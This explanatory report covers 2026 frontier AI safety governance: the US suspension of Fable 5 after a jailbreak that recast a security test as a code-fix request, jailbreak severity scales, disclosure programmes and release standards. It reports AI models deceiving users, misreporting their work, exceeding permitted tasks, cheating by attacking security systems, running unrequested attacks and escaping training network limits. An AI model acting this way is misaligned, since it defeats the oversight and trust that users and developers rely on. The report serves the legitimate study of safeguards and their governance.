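The incidents interrupted some of the testing that release decisions depend on. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular paused the evaluations involved. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. OpenAI announced a review of how it approves giving outside testers internet access and reduced safeguards.

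These precautions affect the evidence about jailbreaks as well as capability. To show that a jailbreak works throughout a long attack, testers need somewhere to let the model carry out the attack. If they can ask only for written answers, they may miss the jailbreaks that matter most. A badly timed pause in testing can also force a developer to either delay the launch or go ahead with only its own results.

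AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is adding network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. Tighter controls make a test less realistic if they remove tools an attacker would have. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling particular connections instead of cutting off the internet.

The interruption was temporary. By 28 September, AISI had published results on whether Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks, this time in simulations. On 1 October, it described further security changes and said that work remained. But Astra had already gone on sale on 3 September, about five weeks after AISI's alert, and its system card included no AISI test of its safeguards. The incident may not be the reason for that omission, but outsiders had less independent evidence about Astra's safeguards than they had about Sol's.

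## What happens when a jailbreak is reported after release?

Tests before release miss some jailbreaks, so developers also rely on people to report the ones they find later. Someone then has to judge how serious the reported jailbreak is, and the response can range from doing nothing to withdrawing the model. In June 2026 the US government made that judgement about a jailbreak of Fable 5 and issued an order that took the model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

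### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a Project Glasswing partner, bypassed its safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Techzine, the researchers had only rephrased a security test as a request to fix code.

After US officials heard about the jailbreak, Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order, effective immediately, barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the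 government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The order also ended defenders' access to Mythos 5. That model already has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards makes no difference to it. The Amazon report alone therefore does not explain why the order covered both models.

Most of the public evidence about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic said that evening that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. CNAS says that the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. CNAS also says researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, while Anthropic's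 later account mentions only Amazon.

These accounts don't establish whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. On the day of the order, the company said it had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order. If Anthropic had to guess which report the government meant, the two sides are unlikely to have agreed on a deadline for a fix. But officials may have raised the problem earlier without sharing the details, in which case CNAS's version could also be right.

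### Did the jailbreak help attackers?

Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Amazon had reported. All eight models it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that the flaws it had seen were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

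This is good evidence that these particular answers were harmless, since an attacker could have got them from several other models. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because Fable 5's unusual skill is finding flaws that other models miss, and a test can reveal that skill only if the code contains such flaws. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability of that kind. To check this, testers would have to try the technique and variations of it on harder targets. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency set up a standing process for testing newly reported jailbreaks this way.

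The exploit code is harder for Anthropic to dismiss. The rules it published in July list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, so the safeguards had failed by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic's 12 June statement described only finding and fixing flaws, and the company disclosed the exploit demonstration on 30 June. Security researchers do often write such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, which fits Anthropic's description of the work as routine and defensive.

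Outsiders had little evidence for judging the jailbreak's severity. Techzine's commentator sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, reviewed parts of the Amazon report. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter for security practitioners, appears to count her among those who share Anthropic's view. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity was still in dispute.

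CNAS also points to a finding that looks more serious than Amazon's. According to Fable 5's model card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks with software tools within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so AISI's was presumably narrower. Still, a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task is closer to what a real attack requires than a request to fix one codebase.

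Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. That follows if the company is right that every current safeguard has narrow jailbreaks. But if the standard also depended on what each jailbreak let an attacker do, it would not necessarily halt those releases.

### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June, the government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group. Anthropic describes the group as US organisations, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes it as selected government organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations and of Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments.

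RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Many Glasswing members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of American and foreign partners.

Before the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train the classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

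When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report and write the same exploit demonstration, so for those flaws the fix changed which model answered more than it changed what the user could learn. The fix protects people only if the jailbreak would also have worked on flaws beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, and Anthropic had argued that the report contained no evidence of this. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the fix gave programmers more false alarms and added very little security.

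CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though the wording is Anthropic's and the company had an obvious interest in it. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement credits CAISI only with the general judgement. If CAISI did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the suspension is harder to explain.

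### Anthropic's severity scale

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

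An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires work at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or a large saving of time for such experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if only some of the model's answers are correct, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
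- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

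If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

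Anthropic's worked examples include both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*), while a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The Log4Shell examples show how the rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have had a large capability gain. If the technique found only that one flaw, its breadth score would have been 0, but Anthropic gives an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as an example of a reason to raise the level. Today the same answer has a capability gain of 0, so scoring stops there, whether or not the technique is public or works on the first try.

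Under the same rule, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with the eight weaker models is sound. The Log4Shell case shows why some rule of this kind is necessary, but Anthropic helped write this one in the weeks after it had used the same argument to defend itself. That is a reason for people outside the company to test the rule, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

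In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum will try it out on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

| | Anthropic's draft, July | The Forum's version 1.0, November |
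|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if existing tools do as well; 4 for expert-level help with severe consequences | 0 if existing tools do as well; 3 if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0 if the technique works on one flaw only | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher the less skill and effort the attacker needs | 0 if an expert has to steer the model; 3 if a novice can automate the attack |
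| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or remains confidential; full score if public | 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Final rating | Sum of the scores, which assessors can raise but not lower | Sum of the scores, within limits set by the capability gain |

In the Forum's scheme, the capability gain score sets a minimum and a maximum for a jailbreak's overall rating. These limits prevent errors that could come from simply adding the scores. A jailbreak that gives an attacker the full power of the unprotected model against one target, but is hard to find and use, might score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. A popular prompt that makes many routine attacks slightly easier might score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10, although the first jailbreak could do much more damage. The limits keep the first from being rated too low and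 the second too high. Anthropic's draft leaves the first case to the assessor's discretion.

A jailbreak can score 0 for capability gain and still be harmful. For example, a jailbroken model might help someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores 0 unless the model does it better. The Forum says that developers should handle such cases through their ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

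As Tom's Hardware describes the scale, a jailbreak that completely unlocks a weak model could qualify for both the lowest score, 0, and the highest, 3. A 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, while a 3 is based on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. The two comparisons don't conflict for the most capable models.

### Who sets the baseline?

Both schemes need a baseline for what attackers can already do. The Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), its report on thresholds for judging when a model becomes dangerous, and said shared practices across the industry might help.

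An assessor has to choose which tools and models to compare, and how long to let them try. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in 90% of attempts and a weaker model finds it in 5%. Given 50 independent attempts, the weaker model has a 92% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.95^50). An assessor could then say that both models "can" find the flaw and score the capability gain as zero. But an attacker who doesn't know where the flaw is would have to check the results of all 50 attempts, most of them worthless. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's draft also counts a large saving in expertise, time or resources as a gain. Assessors will see this difference between the models only if they measure how often each one succeeds, not just whether it ever does.

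The baseline also moves quickly. If models with downloadable weights are four to seven months behind the leaders, as AISI estimated in July, a jailbreak rated severe that month could be rated zero by the following February, even if the jailbroken model hadn't changed. The rating would fall because attackers could get the same help from a downloadable model, so fixing the jailbreak would no longer make much difference, even though nobody was safer.

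One developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity ratings of another's jailbreaks. If a capable model is easy to jailbreak, a rival with better safeguards can count it among the tools attackers already have and conclude that a jailbreak of its own model adds little. That may be correct, but if every developer reasons this way, each can call its own jailbreaks minor while attackers choose among several poorly guarded models.

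0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring guide of a bounty programme for AI flaws, avoids the problem by leaving other tools out. Its score is

10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

where V is the share of developers affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects the technique works on and F the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 developers and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. Anyone with access to the models can calculate this without knowing what the black market offers. But the formula would treat a prompt that finds Log4Shell the same way today as in December 2021, and a jailbreak that works on only one model loses points even if that model is by far the most dangerous.

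### Can developers grade themselves leniently?

Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood attacks, so they have a reason to rate successful attacks as minor. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this incentive obscures how serious jailbreaks are. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, and they decide on their own when to fix them.

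Anthropic's rule that nobody can lower a rating does little to stop a developer from underrating a jailbreak, because it protects only the total and the developer can still give low scores on the axes. This is easiest on capability gain, where a single zero ends the assessment. That axis also leaves the most room for judgement, since the score depends on the choice of baseline.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but want developers to publish scoring rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Researchers could then appeal a developer's rating to an independent assessor. The developer could overrule the assessor only with approval from its own leadership, and would count each such decision in published statistics. A long record of overruled experts would be harder to defend than a single lenient rating.

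The Frontier Model Forum's scheme spreads the work over several companies but doesn't make it independent. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They compete with one another, which may keep them from accepting a rival's excuses, but they all benefit from a rating scale that makes jailbreaks look manageable. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers.

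Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to be run by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing a general scoring system for AI flaws, and the newsletter's author says he is a founding member of that project. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, and would score how dangerous the unlocked help is, how many people can get the jailbreak, and how broadly it works. It would also score depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task using tools. Neither industry scheme scores depth separately, although OpenAI's own case against narrow jailbreaks rests on the length of real attacks.

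A government assessor has no product to protect, but it can overstate a jailbreak's severity. In June the US government acted against Fable 5 without publishing any assessment. A written score would at least have shown which of the government's assumptions Anthropic disputed.

Anthropic's scale may also share a limit of the system it was modelled on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Organisations have long used CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber points out that the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that score as the basis for federal repair deadlines. The newsletter argues that jailbreak ratings will also need to consider what a particular model can access. This matters most when an outsider manipulates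 a company's AI agent. But attackers who jailbreak a model through their own accounts supply the tools and pick the targets, so the model's skill matters more than where a customer has installed it.

### Do minor findings add up?

Even if every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor, as Anthropic maintained, several minor jailbreaks can be dangerous together. Suppose an attack has five stages, and five separate jailbreaks each get the model to help with a different one. The first four don't cover the whole attack, so each may reasonably get a low rating. The fifth covers the remaining stage, although it is no broader or cleverer than the others.

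Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that combines with other unresolved ones. To use this rule, a developer has to keep track of minor findings and test new reports against them, which it might not do for findings it has filed as informational. Rating jailbreaks one at a time also does not account for a competitor's model supplying the missing stage of an attack.

Fixing minor jailbreaks can therefore be worthwhile even when none matters on its own. If a developer had a 50% chance of fixing each of the five, independently of the others, all five would remain open only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). But each fix can also produce false alarms, as the fix for Amazon's technique did, so fixing everything might make the model much less useful to programmers.

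### Where to report a jailbreak

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but the programme doesn't pay for submissions. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

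Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes that reward successful reports of jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These programmes are much more restrictive than Anthropic's cyber programme. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on rules that the developer keeps private. Anthropic's terms require participants to get its express consent before disclosing any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. They suspect that Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because of the pressure the company faced after the suspension, rather than because cyber risks are greater.

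Some secrecy is necessary, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixed it. But a permanent ban on publication keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. It also discourages some capable researchers from taking part. Others post their jailbreaks on social media. Soon after Fable 5's launch, someone known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken it.

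The lack of payment may matter too. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market. Its unpaid cyber programme does nothing to reduce the incentive to sell, although it does help people who want to report a jailbreak and publish their work afterwards.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less, excluding jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including answers about chemical weapons, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not explain how they got it.

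Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within the 18 days between the order and the lifting of the controls, which suggests that a developer can block a single technique quickly. Google's argument is stronger for whole classes of jailbreak. For example, AISI's experts kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI worked on fixing the earlier ones.

### How fast the response has to be

Anthropic said on 30 June that it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic set no limit on how long the severity assessment may take.

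The time spent scoring a reported jailbreak could matter more than the time needed to fix it. An attacker with a model like Astra might need only hours to build an exploit, and could finish before a committee had agreed on a score. A developer could instead restrict the affected function as soon as a credible report arrived and score the jailbreak afterwards. Users would lose some answers for a few days, which would be much less disruptive than losing the whole model.

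Once a fix is ready, a developer that hosts its model can change the safeguards for every user at once, while an ordinary software company has to wait for users to install a patch. Researchers should therefore be able to publish sooner than the 90 days customary for software, provided the fix also stops close variations of the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would receive reports year-round and score them by one standard. It would warn all affected developers and the government at the same time, keep the details secret for a limited period, and pay rewards from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. In July, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, but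 developers can still choose not to respond.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. Officials would then hear of a jailbreak from the developer, along with the developer's view of its severity. The Amazon report reached officials another way, so an independent route for reports would still be useful.

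## By what standard is a release approved, and who decides?

In the United States, the company that built a model normally decides whether to release it. Governments can test the model beforehand if the company agrees, and some can restrict it later. Most written standards are therefore company policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such a policy, and twelve companies had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

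### Who signs off

OpenAI staff describe a model's safeguards and how well they work in an internal safeguards report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

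The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far short of that, and the multi-billion-dollar bank intrusion in OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 might too. OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms, but the framework's condition for a release concerns only severe ones.

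The framework gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

Anthropic sets out its procedure in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports about the company's models and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safeguards. It dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Frontier Model Safety Analysis 2026*, an overview by the software vendor Future AGI (2026), lists sign-off by a Responsible Scaling Officer and oversight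 by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, as internal checks.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, including one for cyberattacks. Before publicly launching a model that has reached such a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

At all three companies, the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to sell the model. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

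### One jailbreak and four standards

If experts find a universal jailbreak within hours and the developer then blocks it, whether the model should be released depends on what the developer must show. Roughly this happened several times with GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

| Standard | Verdict before the fix | Verdict after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No known universal jailbreak | Fail | Pass |
| A minimum cost of finding one | Fail, if a few hours of expert work cost less than the minimum | Unknown until testers search again |
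| No added risk over available models | Pass only if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere | The same, unless the fix also stops similar jailbreaks |
| A full safety case | Fail, unless other safeguards would stop the attack | Pass only if the argument also covers the next jailbreak |

### No known universal jailbreak

This rule is the easiest to understand, but it favors developers that test less. If testers need ten hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a developer that allows one hour of testing has about a 90% chance of a clean result, while one that allows 100 hours has almost no chance. OpenAI let AISI attack Sol repeatedly and published the results, so it would do worse under this rule than a rival that invited no outside testers.

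Specifying in advance how to search for jailbreaks removes much of this incentive. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards specifies a set of popular jailbreak techniques and a method for combining them. To meet the standard, a model needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help from it. According to Timm and colleagues, developers can meet the standard with defences that others have described publicly and already use in their products.

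Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so it might not cover the jailbreak in the example, and the model could pass both before and after the fix. Timm and colleagues accept this limitation. They take a failure as proof that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but they don't claim that a model is secure because it passes.

The standard also depends on what other developers already do. If every developer neglected the same weakness, none would fail because of it. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks and defences change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

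### A minimum cost

Under a cost standard, a model passes if finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker at least a set amount. Suppose the minimum is $10,000 and an expert's time costs $200 an hour. A jailbreak that takes six hours to find costs $1,200, so the model fails. After the developer blocks that jailbreak, testers have to try again to learn what the next one would cost. If they find another in six hours, the fix has not made the model any more expensive to break.

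This standard therefore handles repeated fixes better than a simple ban on known jailbreaks. It also gives developers a reason to publish how long each round of testing took.

No single sum is high enough to deter every attacker. Someone with a 1% chance of stealing $2 million could spend up to $20,000 on the attempt without expecting to lose money, which is more than FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol. A sensible minimum would depend on what the model can do and how quickly the developer notices misuse, and a developer that worked this out would have written much of a safety case.

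### No added risk

Under an added-risk standard, a developer may release a model if it gives attackers nothing they could not already get. Anthropic argued along these lines when it showed that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's findings from Fable 5. OpenAI's framework contains a version of the idea. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

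By this standard, the time it took to find the jailbreak may not matter. If a freely downloadable model could do everything Sol can, even a published universal jailbreak of Sol would add almost no risk. But if no available model came close, a jailbreak that takes only hours to find would be a strong reason to delay release.

The most serious objection is that each release makes the next easier to approve. Suppose each new model increases what attackers can do by 10% over the best model already available, and each developer calls the difference negligible. After ten releases, attackers can do about 2.6 times as much as at the start (1.1^10), even though every release met the standard. The least careful developer of a capable model would in effect set the standard for everyone.

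Supporters of the standard reply that withholding a model protects nobody once a comparable one is available, because attackers will use the other model and defenders will have one tool fewer. This is convincing when the available model has downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them. It is less convincing when that model runs on its company's own servers. The company could fix its safeguards a week later, and attackers would still have the newly released model.

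A fixed baseline would keep the standard from loosening as other tools improve. OpenAI already uses one to decide which dangers to track, asking whether people could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021. A developer could judge its safeguards against the same date. But it would then keep blocking help even after anyone could get it elsewhere for free, which would mostly inconvenience defenders.

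### A full safety case

A safety case has to explain who might attack, what they would need from the model, which safeguards would stop them, and how well tests support each claim. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes similar steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, plans them, gathers evidence, decides how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough.

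Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). In it, a developer has red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and updates the estimate after release.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the jailbreak in the example would count. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to use the model for a serious attack, and 5% of them are willing to put in the hours that a new jailbreak takes. Monitoring stops 90% of those, and 10% of the rest succeed:

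1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.5 serious attacks a year

The fix changes the estimate of 0.5 only if it makes the next jailbreak harder for experts to find. If the extra effort halves the share of people who persist, the estimate falls to 0.25.

The weakness of a safety case is that its estimate depends on numbers developers choose, often with little evidence. In this example, if monitoring stops 50% of the attackers instead of 90%, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 2.5. A long document can make guesses look like measurements. There is also no agreement on what result would be acceptable or, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, on how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve.

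But the simpler standards depend on guesses too. A developer that releases a model because its safeguards block every known jailbreak assumes the next one will take a long time to find or will do little harm. In a safety case, the developer has to write that assumption down, and an outside expert can then dispute it.

OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6 has the outline of a safety case. OpenAI reasoned that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so it judged the risk "sufficiently minimized". It did so even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find more. A model can therefore meet this standard even if experts can find universal jailbreaks for it without great difficulty.

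### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

The framework's rule for Critical models is stricter: OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it stopped only some of the work. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

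Whether this followed the rule is open to interpretation. OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical when it paused the work, and it is unclear whether the new requirements count as the missing standard. OpenAI was also changing the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The article put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

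On 1 September OpenAI said that the safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" attackers from using it to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards against these requirements and concluded that they were sufficient for release. It attached no numbers to "robustly" or "quickly".

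Some of the evidence concerned the model's own behavior. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

AISI published contrasting results on 28 September. It tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, in simulations where the model could attack targets outside its task. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two tests gave the model different opportunities to overreach, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that Astra had learned to avoid one kind of overreach without becoming more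 restrained in general.

The delay produced stronger safeguards, and OpenAI accepted that they would interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted. But OpenAI never announced when it would otherwise have released Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's behaviour towards its own users, not jailbreaks.

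*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when it was unsafe to do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but the same persistence could lead it to exceed its limits.

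OpenAI did not publish the standard that the model had failed to meet. Still, the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal process can stop a product, since the company gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference. The decision also came at a time of heavy scrutiny. On 20 September, another OpenAI model had bypassed the network restrictions on its training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

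Sol was released despite its jailbreaks, but GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct stopped its release. One likely reason is that a developer can block a jailbreak with a new classifier in days, but may have to retrain a model that oversteps its instructions. A jailbreak also does harm only when someone wants to misuse the model, whereas a model that exceeds its permissions can harm an honest customer.

On 18 November, OpenAI described its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's summary, the company now uses safety cases to require stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, and it accepts that this will slow its releases. It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The safety cases concern the model's own behaviour, so they do not settle how OpenAI should judge a jailbreak.

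### Testing by agreement

Government testers see a model before release only if its developer lets them. In the US, the main testing body is CAISI. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. They would also receive the model's safeguards, help from Anthropic's staff, and computing power for their tests.

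By November the centre was poorly equipped to use such offers. Now called CAISSI, it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which carries an Associated Press report. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the connection might bring the centre more influence and money.

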